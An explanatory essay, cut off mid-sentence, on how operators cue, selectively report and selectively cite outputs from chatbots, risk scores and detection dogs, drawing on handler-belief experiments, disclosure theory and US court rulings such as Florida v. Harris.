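# How people cue, select and cite machine outputs to justify decisions they have already made

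## What it means to relay a machine's output, and how the relay can fail

People who run detection equipment, scoring software or trained animals often do so on someone else's behalf. A police officer testifies that a dog alerted to a car. A court employee hands a judge a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a new offence. An analyst gives a detective the name that a face recognition search returned. The people who receive these reports did not watch the machine work and can seldom run it again, so they depend on the person who ran it. That person may have already formed a view of the case, and that view can influence the report. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

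An *operator* runs a machine and tells a *reader* what it indicated. Telling the reader is the *relay*. The reader relies on the operator's report without seeing the machine work. Readers include judges, supervisors, auditors and defendants. A detection dog counts as a machine here.

For example, a sales manager has interviewed two finalists for a job and privately settled on one, but the company's director has to approve the hire. The manager gives both applications to a chatbot, asks which candidate is stronger, and writes to the director that the software ranked her candidate first. If she asked a neutral question, asked it once, and would have reported either answer, the director has learned something. Otherwise, her statement could be true but of almost no use to the director.

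### How a decision gets into the report

The manager may have led the machine to its answer. The question "I was very impressed by the first candidate, do you agree that she is stronger?" already contains the manager's answer. *Cueing* means influencing the output of a machine or animal, knowingly or not, towards what the operator already believes. It is possible only when the output depends on how the operator behaves, as when a dog responds to its handler or a language model to the wording of a prompt, so a bathroom scale can't be cued.

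She might instead have asked a neutral question five times, got a mixture of answers, and forwarded one that named her candidate. This is *selective reporting*, which means passing on only some of the outputs one has obtained or has available. The answer she forwarded was not cued or altered, but her report misleads because it omits the others.

In *selective citation*, the operator names the output as a reason when it agrees with the decision and does not mention it otherwise. The pattern is visible only across many decisions. Suppose the manager makes twenty hires in a year, consults the chatbot once for each, and mentions it only in the twelve memos where it agreed with her. No memo contains a false statement, but a director who reads all twenty will see agreement every time the chatbot is mentioned. The manager can cite selectively even if the outputs are in a file that the director could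 open.

The manager can also *change the tool or its inputs* before the machine runs. She can tell the chatbot to give double weight to industry experience, which her candidate has, or leave a page out of the rival's application. She can also lower the minimum score at which the software recommends an offer. That leaves every candidate's score unchanged, because the score only estimates how likely an outcome is, while the *recommendation* is about what to do in response. An organisation can alter either one alone. These changes are harder to spot than the other distortions because someone has already shaped the outputs, even if the reader receives all of them in full.

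Each of these failures can be deliberate or unwitting. A manager may write the leading question on purpose to fool the director, or she may write it without noticing because she has already made up her mind. Without meaning to mislead anyone, she may also rerun the chatbot because the first answer "missed the point", forget the occasions when it disagreed, and correct the criteria only when they give a result that looks wrong to her. The leading question biases the answer equally in both cases, so motive makes no difference to a reader weighing the report, though it matters a great deal for blame and remedies. Penalties may deter a liar, but they don't prevent cues that an operator doesn't know she is giving, which is why experiments on detection dogs control what the handlers believe. Outputs that track an operator's beliefs are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of dishonesty.

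### Automation bias runs the other way

The main concern in most writing about automated advice is that people defer to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, follow earlier work in dividing it into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a strict measure of errors of commission from an earlier review, counting the cases in which wrong machine output led a person to change a correct first judgment.

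In automation bias, the output influences the person's decision, whereas in the hiring example the decision influences the output or how it is reported. Either way, the file shows a human and a machine in agreement. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the person thought *before* seeing the output, which few workplaces keep. Kahn and colleagues collected this record by having respondents identify a military target before they received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, after which they could change their answer. The 236 West Point cadets in the study were less prone to over-reliance than a comparable public sample of 702 people from nine countries, though the researchers do not claim to have shown that training was the cause.

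People also err by rejecting correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment.

People may also defer to a recommendation without trusting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who follows advice because a mistake is worse for her if she has departed from it. Let *a* be the loss from jailing a defendant who would have behaved, and *b* the loss from releasing one who goes on to offend. Release is the better choice if the probability that the defendant will offend is no higher than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Now let *d* be the judge's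 additional loss if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and he offends. The threshold drops to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*). If all three losses are equal, it drops from a half to a third. A judge who has taken the recommendation into account and still puts the probability at 40% should then release the defendant, but she detains him because the recommendation has made a mistaken release worse for her. The defendant loses the benefit of anything the judge learned in court that the algorithm didn't have.

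Cueing and over-reliance can occur together when an operator leads the machine to a result and a reader trusts that result because they have heard how accurate the machine is. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one. If that carries over to readers, those who know about a detector's excellent test record are the most vulnerable to being misled by an operator who cues it.

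### Laundering, and its opposite

A manager who has chosen a candidate and tells the director that the software chose her presents her own choice as the finding of a machine. That is *laundering of discretion*. The most careful account of it comes from three philosophers, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, who later gave it a chapter in their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021). On their definition, a person launders her agency when five things hold together:

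1. She is morally responsible for some domain.
2. She sees to it that something else (a process, a person, an entity) plays a causal part in what happens there.
3. She credits it, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so she obscures how far she herself caused the result.
5. As a consequence, she fails to account adequately for events she must answer for.

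In their model case, which involves no computer, a department chair wants to abolish a subfield and has the authority to do it, but wants to avoid angering its supporters. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the complaints arrive she points to the committee. A second chair also knows how any committee would vote, but appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. Both committees vote the same way, but the second chair has laundered nothing, because setting up the committee is all she did and she can explain it honestly.

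Rubel and colleagues think laundering is wrong because it cuts off other people's ability to demand reasons. This holds even if the decision was a good one, whether because the subfield deserved to go or because the sales manager picked the better candidate. They leave open how far laundering has to be intentional. Their definition seems to allow an inadvertent version, and they regard its moral weight as unsettled.

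An *override*, a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, is not laundering if the operator makes it openly. Suppose the manager writes that the software ranked the other candidate first and that she disagrees, because the ranking could not account for how the two handled a difficult client in the trial week. She has not claimed neutral authority for her choice or hidden any part of her role, so conditions 3 to 5 all fail. She may be wrong, but the director has the output, the departure and the reason, and can question all of them. Overrides can also improve decisions when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks. Selective citation destroys the record of overrides, because only the agreements remain in the memos.

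Rubel and colleagues discuss a harder case, that of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced in the maximum range after referring to high risk scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS. They conclude that no laundering took place, because the judge gave independent reasons and the state's supreme court required trial courts to have such reasons. They add that if the judge had written only that he agreed with the score, he would have obscured his own part in the decision. Their conclusion depends heavily on the judge's independent reasons being his real ones, which a written judgment cannot establish. They acknowledge that he may have been confabulating, in which case his explanation would have hidden the machine's influence rather than his own.

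Institutions can launder too. Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on a proprietary score that the teachers could not audit, which Rubel and colleagues count as a clear instance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses the term "value laundering" for agencies that hide political choices, such as which errors to tolerate, in the settings of an opaque system. The paper proposes making agencies describe in the administrative record how they chose those settings. This requirement is aimed at people who change the tool, whom a rule about reporting outputs would not cover.

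Responsibility can also shift from the machine to the person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes accidents in which a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, but the headlines focused on human error. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention moved quickly to the safety driver, although the software had misclassified the victim and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Elish argues that this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because rules and design can make the human the only part of the system that can be at fault. For example,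 a certified autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

A launderer has control but uses the machine to avoid responsibility, while a person in a crumple zone takes the blame for a machine they don't control. Rules for operators have to account for both risks, because letting operators blame the machine invites laundering, and making them answer for everything it does may create a crumple zone.

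### What a distorted report is worth

We can calculate how much damage cueing does by using the output's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the output is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader multiplies their starting odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the output is not evidence either way.

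Suppose a detector alerts in 90% of cases where its target is present (its sensitivity) and in 10% of cases where the target is absent. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. Suppose also that everything known beforehand, including the operator's suspicion, puts the chance that the target is present at 30%. In 1,000 such cases, the 300 with the target produce 270 alerts and the other 700 produce 70. An alert therefore raises the chance from 30% to 270/340, or about 79%.

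If the operator's suspicion influences the detector, the detector might alert in 97% of suspected cases where the target is present and 85% of those where it is absent.

| | Alerts if present | Alerts if absent | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Chance after an alert | Chance after no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncued | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 4.5% |
| Cued | 97% | 85% | 1.14 | 33% | 8% |

The alert was once decisive but now carries almost no information, because the detector alerts in 886 of every 1,000 uses. A reader who trusts the published error rates will still arrive at 79%. She then counts the operator's suspicion twice, since it was already included in the initial 30% and also prompted the alert. If she never heard about the suspicion, she instead mistakes a person's hunch for an instrument reading.

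In the table, cueing raised the detector's sensitivity, so anyone who tests it only on cases where the target is present will conclude that it has improved. When a cued detector gives no alert, that result is still quite informative, because it goes against what the operator expected.

Selective reporting misleads when an operator runs a detector repeatedly and reports only an alert. If the uncued detector runs five times on a case where nothing is there, and the runs are independent, the chance that all five produce no alert is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of at least one false positive for the operator to report. A reader told only that "it alerted" assumes a false alarm rate of 10%, when the real rate is about four times that. The true likelihood ratio for "at least one alert in five" is about 2.4, which raises a 30% chance that something is there only to 51%. The full record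 could weaken the operator's case far more. One alert and four blanks would lower that 30% chance to below 0.1%.

That calculation assumes independent errors, but repeated runs of one machine on one case often share errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, every run gives the same result, and the false alarm rate stays at 10% after five runs. Reality will often lie in between. Suppose 5% of innocent cases have some feature that triggers the detector on every run, and the rest trigger it at random often enough to bring the overall rate per run to 10%. Five runs then produce at least one false alarm in about 27.5% of innocent cases. Correlation therefore makes an operator less likely to find a false alarm to cite, but it also lets her overstate the evidence by citing repeated agreement. Five false alarms in a row would occur in one in 100,000 innocent cases if the runs were independent,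 but in one in ten if they were perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, her report that she asked five times and got the same answer adds nothing to the first answer.

### What silence tells a reader

The operator often does not mention the machine. If the reader knows that the uncued detector ran and that the operator would have reported an alert, the reader can treat silence as a report of no alert, and the chance falls from 30% to 4.5%.

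The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this idea into a general argument in the early 1980s. Suppose the chatbot gives the manager's candidate a score from 1 to 10. The manager can show or withhold the score but cannot forge it, and the director knows both that it exists and that she wants the hire. If she says nothing, the director might at first assume an average score of 5.5. But a manager with a 6 or more would do better to show it, so silence must mean 5 or less, with an average of 3. A manager with a 4 or 5 would then rather show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only a manager with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the director can take silence to mean the worst possible score. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer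 who knows that the salesman has other charts should wonder why he chose to show this one.

Real readers often fail to work out what an omission implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least when they got no repeated feedback. Judges and directors seldom get such feedback promptly. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that tailor what they disclose, and there too the consequences depend on whether the audience is wary.

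The argument fails when the reader does not know there is an output to withhold. A director who does not know that the manager consulted a chatbot cannot hold her silence against her. In the detector case, a reader who hears nothing and thinks there is an even chance that anyone ran the machine should lower their estimate only from 30% to about 20%, and a reader who never considers the possibility stays at 30%. Similarly, someone who knows of one run and receives one result has no reason to suspect four more. A plain log of every use, kept where the operator cannot edit it, is useful beyond its entries because it lets the reader draw the right conclusion from a gap.

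Someone who reports a result in full can still influence the decision by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both start from a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The law obliges the prosecutor to report the full result of the investigation, but the prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to conduct. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. A flag then means exactly a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty. This judge knows exactly how the test works. A judge who mistook it for the uncued detector, with its ratio of 9, would convict the same 60 people but believe that about 79% of them were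 guilty.

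## Experiments on detection dogs and their handlers

### Clever Hans

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof and usually getting them right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny changes in posture and facial expression that his trainer or onlookers made without knowing it. *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection* recounts that Hans could not perform unless he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. Even Pfungst could not control his own body language well enough to stop the horse from reading it.

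Dogs are also very good at following human signals. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) cites an experiment in which about half the dogs went to an empty bowl that a person was pointing at, instead of a bowl in which they had seen and smelled food. Detection training may strengthen this tendency. Handlers teach a dog to *alert*, which usually means to sit or bark at the source of a smell, and at first they prompt it when it shows interest in the target. The dog could learn to respond to the prompts as well as the smell.

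### A search with nothing to find

Lit and colleagues recruited 18 teams, each consisting of a handler and a dog with law enforcement certification. Thirteen teams searched for drugs, three for explosives and two for both. The researchers prepared four rooms in a church and hid no drugs or explosives in any of them, so they counted every alert as false. The rooms differed as follows:

- They left one room as it was.
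- In another, they taped a sheet of red paper to a cabinet door.
- In another, they hid a decoy, consisting of two sausages and a new tennis ball, inside a cabinet.
- In the last, they hid the same kind of decoy in an electric fryer and taped red paper to the outside.

The handlers' instructions said that each room might contain up to three targets and that red paper would mark a target in two of the rooms, but did not mention the decoys. To make the story believable, the experimenter carried closed containers of marijuana and gunpowder into each room and briefly set them down by the door. Each team searched every room twice, for up to five minutes each time. The experiment was double-blind, since neither the handlers nor the observers in the rooms knew what was there.

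The handlers called 225 alerts. Only 21 of the 144 searches (15%) ended without one.

| Room | Alerts called | Alerts at the marker or decoy | Searches with no alert (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 57 | – | 7 |
| Red paper | 57 | 32 | 4 |
| Hidden decoy | 56 | 18 | 8 |
| Red paper on decoy | 55 | 29 | 2 |

The red paper had a large effect on where handlers called alerts, but it did not increase the average number of alerts. In the room that had only a marker, handlers called an alert at the paper in 32 of the 36 searches. The unmarked decoy, which might interest a dog but meant nothing to its handler, drew an alert in half of the searches. In the room with nothing added, handlers called alerts most often at an air conditioner (11 alerts). Fewer searches ended without any alert in the marked rooms (6) than in the unmarked rooms (15), while the decoys barely changed that count.

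Some of these comparisons are statistically weak. The difference between the markers and the unmarked decoy was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in alert-free searches was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the test treated each team's repeated searches as independent. One team appears never to have alerted. The other 17 teams completed 2 of 68 searches without an alert in the marked rooms, and 11 of 68 in the unmarked rooms.

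A bigger limitation is that handlers had reason to expect a target in all four rooms. Lit and colleagues regard the number of false alerts as confirmation that handlers' beliefs affect performance, but without a room that handlers believed to be empty, nobody can tell how many of the 225 alerts would have occurred without that expectation. The better evidence is that alerts clustered around a piece of paper that was significant only because of what handlers believed about it. The experiment also can't yield a likelihood ratio for an alert, because none of the rooms held a target.

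### Cued dogs and misreported dogs

The observers recorded the alerts that handlers called, without judging whether the dog had really given one. A recorded alert at the red paper could therefore mean that the handler had cued the dog, or that the handler had misreported the dog's behavior, either by mistaking ordinary sniffing for an alert or by calling an alert while knowing that the dog had not given one.

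Lit and colleagues think cueing is the most likely explanation. An alert is an obvious behaviour that handlers train themselves to recognise, and the observers, who were familiar with detection dogs, were visibly surprised when they learned there had been no targets. The experimenter also heard that three handlers had admitted to openly cueing their dogs at the markers. The researchers could not settle the question because they had no video. They argue that having the observers score the dogs' behaviour would not have helped much, because the observers could have shared the handlers' expectations.

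The three handlers who reportedly cued their dogs did so on purpose, but this does not show that they meant to deceive anyone. They had been misled into thinking that the paper marked a real target, and may have thought they were helping a slow dog. Other handlers could have given cues without noticing. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, list some that Papet saw while training and testing security teams: changing pace, tightening the leash, staring at a possible hiding place, returning to a spot the dog had already sniffed, or reaching for the reward too soon. They also describe an experiment in which dogs followed human scent taken from car bomb debris. Two dogs alerted to the wrong person, and the researchers concluded from the video that the handlers had cued them, presumably unintentionally. This is direct evidence of the mechanism that Lit and colleagues could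 only infer, but it comes from only two dogs doing a different task.

### The objections

The study angered many dog trainers and handlers. In March 2011 the Scientific Working Group on Dog and Orthogonal Detector Guidelines (SWGDOG), which wrote best-practice guidance for detection dog teams, published a critical commentary by its members. Ensminger, who writes on the law of police dogs, and Papet, who runs a dog-training company, criticised the study in detail the same year.

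Ensminger and Papet's main objection is that the rooms may not have been free of target odours. The experimenter had carried about 170 grams of gunpowder into them in a canvas bag, while many trainers use one to ten grams, and some use canvas bags specifically to strengthen a smell. Ensminger and Papet think the researchers should have included rooms that had never held drugs or explosives. They add that the rooms used in the experiment also held art supplies and a first-aid kit, which may have contained chemicals the dogs recognised, and that dogs may have reacted to saliva left by earlier dogs.

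Lit and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They pointed out that no dog alerted at the doors where the containers had stood, and that stray odours would not explain why alerts clustered at the markers. They also argued that detection dogs learn to find the source of a smell and ignore scattered traces. Ensminger and Papet reject this last point because many training programmes teach dogs to follow scattered traces to the source.

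Contamination could explain some of the alerts at air conditioners and first-aid kits, and the lack of an uncontaminated room makes the total of 225 alerts harder to interpret. But contamination doesn't explain the clustering at the red paper well, because the experimenter kept the paper in a separate briefcase, away from the drugs and gunpowder. She might conceivably have carried a trace to it on her hands, but she also placed the decoys, and the unmarked decoy drew fewer alerts.

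Ensminger and Papet also argue that the experiment differs from an ordinary traffic stop. They compare it to a case in which police have watched someone drive off with a pound of marijuana and leave the car without it, so the handler is practically certain the drugs are inside. More often, an officer finds a driver suspicious and brings in a dog to check. Ensminger and Papet accept that the handler may have some expectation of finding drugs then too, but think it would be weaker.

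This fairly limits how far the result generalises, though some handlers describe quite strong expectations in the field. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR, the American public radio network, that officers mainly use the dogs to confirm what they already suspect, and that the dogs alert about 99% of the time. He attributed the rate to officers already knowing what is in the car. An alert rate that high could mean that the officers are nearly always right, or that the dogs are simply responding to their handlers' suspicions.

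Ensminger and Papet criticize the study, but they think courts should hear about it when deciding how much weight to give an alert, a question American judges have since had to consider. They recommend that training and testing include searches with nothing to find, and that field records cover every search, including those without an alert. They write that if a handler passes a hunch to the dog, the alert gives the hunch no independent support.

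Repeating the experiment with video and an uncontaminated control room could have resolved much of this dispute, but Lit could not get handlers to cooperate again. Seven years later she described the study to NPR as "a real career-ender". Cynthia Otto, director of a working dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people felt the researchers had duped them. The hobby blog *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014) describes a counter-test, posted online in 2012, whose results suggested that dogs indicated target scents regardless of what their handlers believed. In that test, false alerts also seemed to rise with handlers' belief, but not by a statistically significant amount. The blog's brief description is not enough evidence to weigh against the published experiment.

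### A test with real targets and video

Nine years after Lit's paper, DeChant, Ford and Hall wrote in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020) that nobody had followed up on Lit's work. They wanted a more realistic test, because handlers in the field are usually unsure whether a target is present. They recruited 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for essential oils in competitions, and filmed them searching three areas in order. The first two areas each had one hidden target, or *hide*, and the third had none. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was blank, and told the rest only that they would search three areas. Whenever a handler called an alert, the experimenter immediately said whether it was correct.

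Half of the professional teams found the target in the first area, and 65% found it in the second. In the blank area, 40% called a false alert, compared with 15% in each of the other areas. Sport teams called a false alert there 51% of the time. Knowing the number of hides did not significantly affect these false alerts for professional teams (p = 0.47) or sport teams (p = 0.62).

These handlers called false alerts in the blank area even though they had received no false tips. For the professional teams, an alert somewhere in an area was only about 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely when the area had a target as when it was blank. The range reflects uncertainty about how many teams called both a correct and a false alert in the same area. A likelihood ratio that low would raise a 30% chance that a target is present to only 38–44%. The result can't be treated as an error rate for police dogs, because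 there were only 20 teams and the blank area always came last. But it suggests that some of the alerts in Lit's church would have occurred without any red paper.

The null result on handler knowledge is much less informative, partly because each group had only ten professional teams. Eight of the 20 teams called a false alert in the blank area. If six of those had been in the uninformed group and two in the informed group (60% versus 20%), an exact statistical test would still have given a p-value of about 0.17. The experiment could therefore have missed a very large effect.

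It is also doubtful that the groups held different beliefs. In a survey after the searches, informed and uninformed handlers reported similar expectations of finding a target in the blank area (p = 0.82). DeChant and colleagues suggest that handlers may have misremembered, suspected a trick, or been reluctant to admit that the information had influenced them. The groups' beliefs probably differed somewhat, because uninformed sport teams searched the blank area for 69 seconds longer than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Among professional teams, neither search time nor looking back differed significantly.

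The result is harder to interpret because half of the professional teams missed the first target. An informed handler who missed it could reasonably conclude that the first area was the blank one and that the third must contain a target. The information would then have raised the expectation it was supposed to lower. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the sport teams that had found both targets and again saw no difference in false alerts, but this left only 18 teams. Two of the eight informed handlers in that subset called a false alert even though they knew there were no more targets to find.

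DeChant and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not create a strong belief in handlers that a target was present. It varied only whether handlers knew how many targets there were, whereas Lit and colleagues gave handlers a specific false location. The DeChant result therefore gives little reason to doubt that a handler's confident belief about a particular spot can produce a false alert there.

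In the videos, when a team missed a target, the dog had usually sniffed at it for longer than at a comparable spot nearby, by about 9.5 seconds for professional dogs and 3 seconds for sport dogs. An attentive handler might notice the longer sniff, which the dog's formal alert leaves out, and search the spot again. But a handler who lingers there may also cue the dog to give a false alert. The nine dogs studied in *You Are Not My Handler!* found more targets with their usual handler than with another person, for whom three of them did not work at all. Replacing handlers with strangers who have no view of the case could therefore make the dogs find fewer targets.

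### Who else knows the answer

In a single-blind test, the handler does not know where the target is but an evaluator in the room does. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, a 2020 review, warns that the evaluator's behaviour can give the location away to both the dog and the handler. Operational teams often prefer such tests because the evaluator can confirm a correct alert immediately, so the handler can reward the dog in time. Nobody knows the answer in a real search, so the review describes double-blind tests as the only ones that truly reflect operations.

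In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues compared the two methods with 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams, and found no significant difference in accuracy. However, the same experimenter knew the target's location in both searches. In the search they called double-blind, she faced a wall instead of watching. *Double-Blind Assessment*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is stricter. It requires that neither the assessor nor the handler know where the target is or whether there is one.

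DeChant and colleagues point out that the experimenter was also a trained researcher who knew about unintentional cues, and that a judge who wanted a dog to pass might behave differently. Both searches contained a target, and accuracy measured whether the team found it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about false alerts in empty rooms, where a handler's expectations could do the most harm.

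Some certifiers use stricter tests. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed one for the Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association in which nobody in the room knows where the drugs are. He told NPR that he rolls dice to choose the hiding places so that handlers cannot guess a pattern. Sometimes the dice produce several searches in a row with no drugs. Some new teams failed such a sequence at one certification event, and Helfers believes this was because the handlers could not stop expecting to find drugs. They "overworked" the car, in his words, and may have seen alerts that weren't there. This is an anecdote, but a test without empty searches would miss this kind of error.

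Helfers finds his approach hard to sell because handlers dislike hearing that they may be cueing their dogs without knowing it. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who now testifies as an expert for defence lawyers, told NPR that he thinks cueing begins subconsciously, but that handlers may eventually find it an easy way to get results. He offers no data, and neither the church experiment nor DeChant's measured how handlers change over a career.

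### The explosives-dog standard

American agencies and associations certify detection dog teams with many different tests, so certification alone may not show how far to trust a particular team. In 2014 NIST set up the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) to coordinate forensic standards, and OSAC's subcommittee on dogs and sensors took over SWGDOG's work. The subcommittee developed *ANSI/ASB Standard 092*, a voluntary national standard for training and certifying dogs that detect explosives, which joined OSAC's registry of standards in 2022.

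*Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports the first field test of the standard. Between July 2024 and May 2025, the researchers tested 56 working teams at an office building, a university and a prison in different parts of the United States. The teams completed the standard's own tests, such as searches of rooms, vehicles and parcels, and more realistic scenarios, such as checking people with baggage. Some searches contained only distracting smells and no explosives.

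None of the teams would have passed the certification. Correct and false alerts varied considerably between the three sites, and success also depended on the type of explosive. The researchers attribute much of the variation to differences in the training materials available to the teams. Sealed parcels were especially difficult. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, a follow-up paper from November 2026, reports that 5% of the dogs detected the explosives in taped boxes on the first day and 67% on the second. When the researchers folded the boxes shut without tape and left them almost empty, the rates were 70% and 100%. These failures seem to reflect gaps in what the dogs had learned about sealed boxes, and can be explained without handler belief.

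Karpinsky and colleagues found that teams performed similarly on the standard's tests and in the realistic scenarios, and conclude that the tests may predict how well teams work in the field. But no team passed, so the study could not compare teams that meet the standard with teams that don't. It was also a *black box* study, which measures how often a method gives the right answer without investigating how. The researchers note that a wrong result can come from the dog or from a handler who misreads it, and that in practice the handler's call determines the outcome. Such a test measures the reliability of the whole team, including how reliably the handler relays the dog's response, but it can't show how much the handler's beliefs contribute to the errors unless someone also varies those beliefs.

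Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, argues in Florida International University's article *new study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* that handlers are not getting the support they need. She does not think Standard 092 is too demanding. *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of explosives-dog handlers in 29 states, which received 102 responses, 62 of them complete. Of the respondents, 90% trained for more than four hours a week and 92% worked where certification was compulsory, yet 69% were unfamiliar with OSAC's dogs subcommittee and 44% had never heard of Standard 092. Only 21% had read it, 23% had trained their dogs according to it, and 14% had certified a dog under it.

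The true figures may be even lower, because Sucher and colleagues recruited handlers through social media and emails to dog-detection associations, which probably reached people more familiar than average with national standards. Among the respondents, 74% had a certificate from a national organisation, so "nationally certified" does not necessarily mean that a dog has met the national standard.

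## Drug-dog alerts in American courts

American police may search a car without a warrant if they have *probable cause*, meaning that the facts they know would give a reasonable person grounds to see a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. A reliable dog's alert can be enough by itself, because courts treat it as a sign that the dog has smelled drugs. Judges rely heavily on certificates when they decide whether a dog is reliable.

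The question usually reaches a judge when a defendant asks the court to *suppress* the drugs, that is, to exclude them as evidence because the search was unlawful. A driver whose car contained no drugs has nothing to suppress and would have to file a lawsuit. Judges therefore hear mostly about alerts that led police to drugs.

### A file without false alerts

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking, had an open can of beer, and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley walked his German shepherd, Aldo, around it, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him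 again. Aldo again alerted at the driver's door handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

Wheetley acknowledged in court that he kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. If a dog alerted on twenty cars and five of those alerts led to arrests, its file would look the same as that of a dog that alerted on only five cars, all leading to arrests. This is in effect selective reporting, although Wheetley described the practice openly and nothing suggests that he meant to mislead anyone.

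Florida's supreme court ruled that the state must always produce a drug dog's field records, including alerts that led to no find, partly to expose handlers who cue their dogs, consciously or not. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion gives several reasons for distrusting field records. If a dog misses the drugs in a car, the officer normally does not search, so nobody learns of the miss. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be too well hidden or too small in quantity to find, or the dog may have smelled residue from drugs that were there earlier. Controlled tests avoid these problems because the people who set them up know where the drugs are.

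Kagan also objected to requiring any one kind of record, since a new dog has no field record. She concluded that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after controlled tests, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause unless other evidence contradicts this.

Kagan was right that field records don't show when a dog overlooks drugs. But a judge reviewing a search needs to know how often an alert leads to a find, and a complete field record measures that directly. A dog that alerts to residual odour from last week's marijuana has made no mistake, but this does less to justify the search, because the car no longer contains marijuana. Kagan answered that a well-trained dog's alert normally makes a find probable enough anyway. That is a factual claim, and field records are the obvious way to check it.

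Controlled tests can fail to show how a handler's suspicion affects the dog. Wheetley hid the drugs himself in Aldo's weekly exercises, so he knew where the dog should alert. Harris's lawyers first complained about too little blind testing when the case reached the Supreme Court, and Kagan held that this was too late. All 18 teams in Lit's church experiment were also certified.

Kagan argued that police have a strong incentive to train dogs well, since inaccurate dogs waste officers' time and expose them to needless risk. The argument is persuasive when the officer has no opinion about the car, but an officer who already wants to search it benefits even from a false alert, because the alert permits the search.

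Under the ruling, defendants can still challenge the certifier's methods, and field history "may sometimes be relevant". Kagan also accepted that an alert might not justify a search if the officer cued the dog, "consciously or not". Cueing is hard to prove, however, because a handler who does it without noticing will honestly testify that he didn't.

### How much Lex's alert could add

In October 2010 police in Bloomington, Illinois, stopped Larry Bentley after his car crossed a lane line, and called in a drug dog named Lex. Lex alerted, and officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment. When Bentley appealed, Chief Judge Wood (2015) wrote in *United States of America v. Larry Bentley* that Lex had alerted on 93% of the vehicles he sniffed in the field, and that officers had found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts.

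In 100 such vehicles, Lex alerts on 93 and officers find drugs in about 55. So at least 55% of the vehicles held drugs before Lex sniffed any of them. Nobody knows what was in the seven on which he did not alert, but the possibilities are limited:

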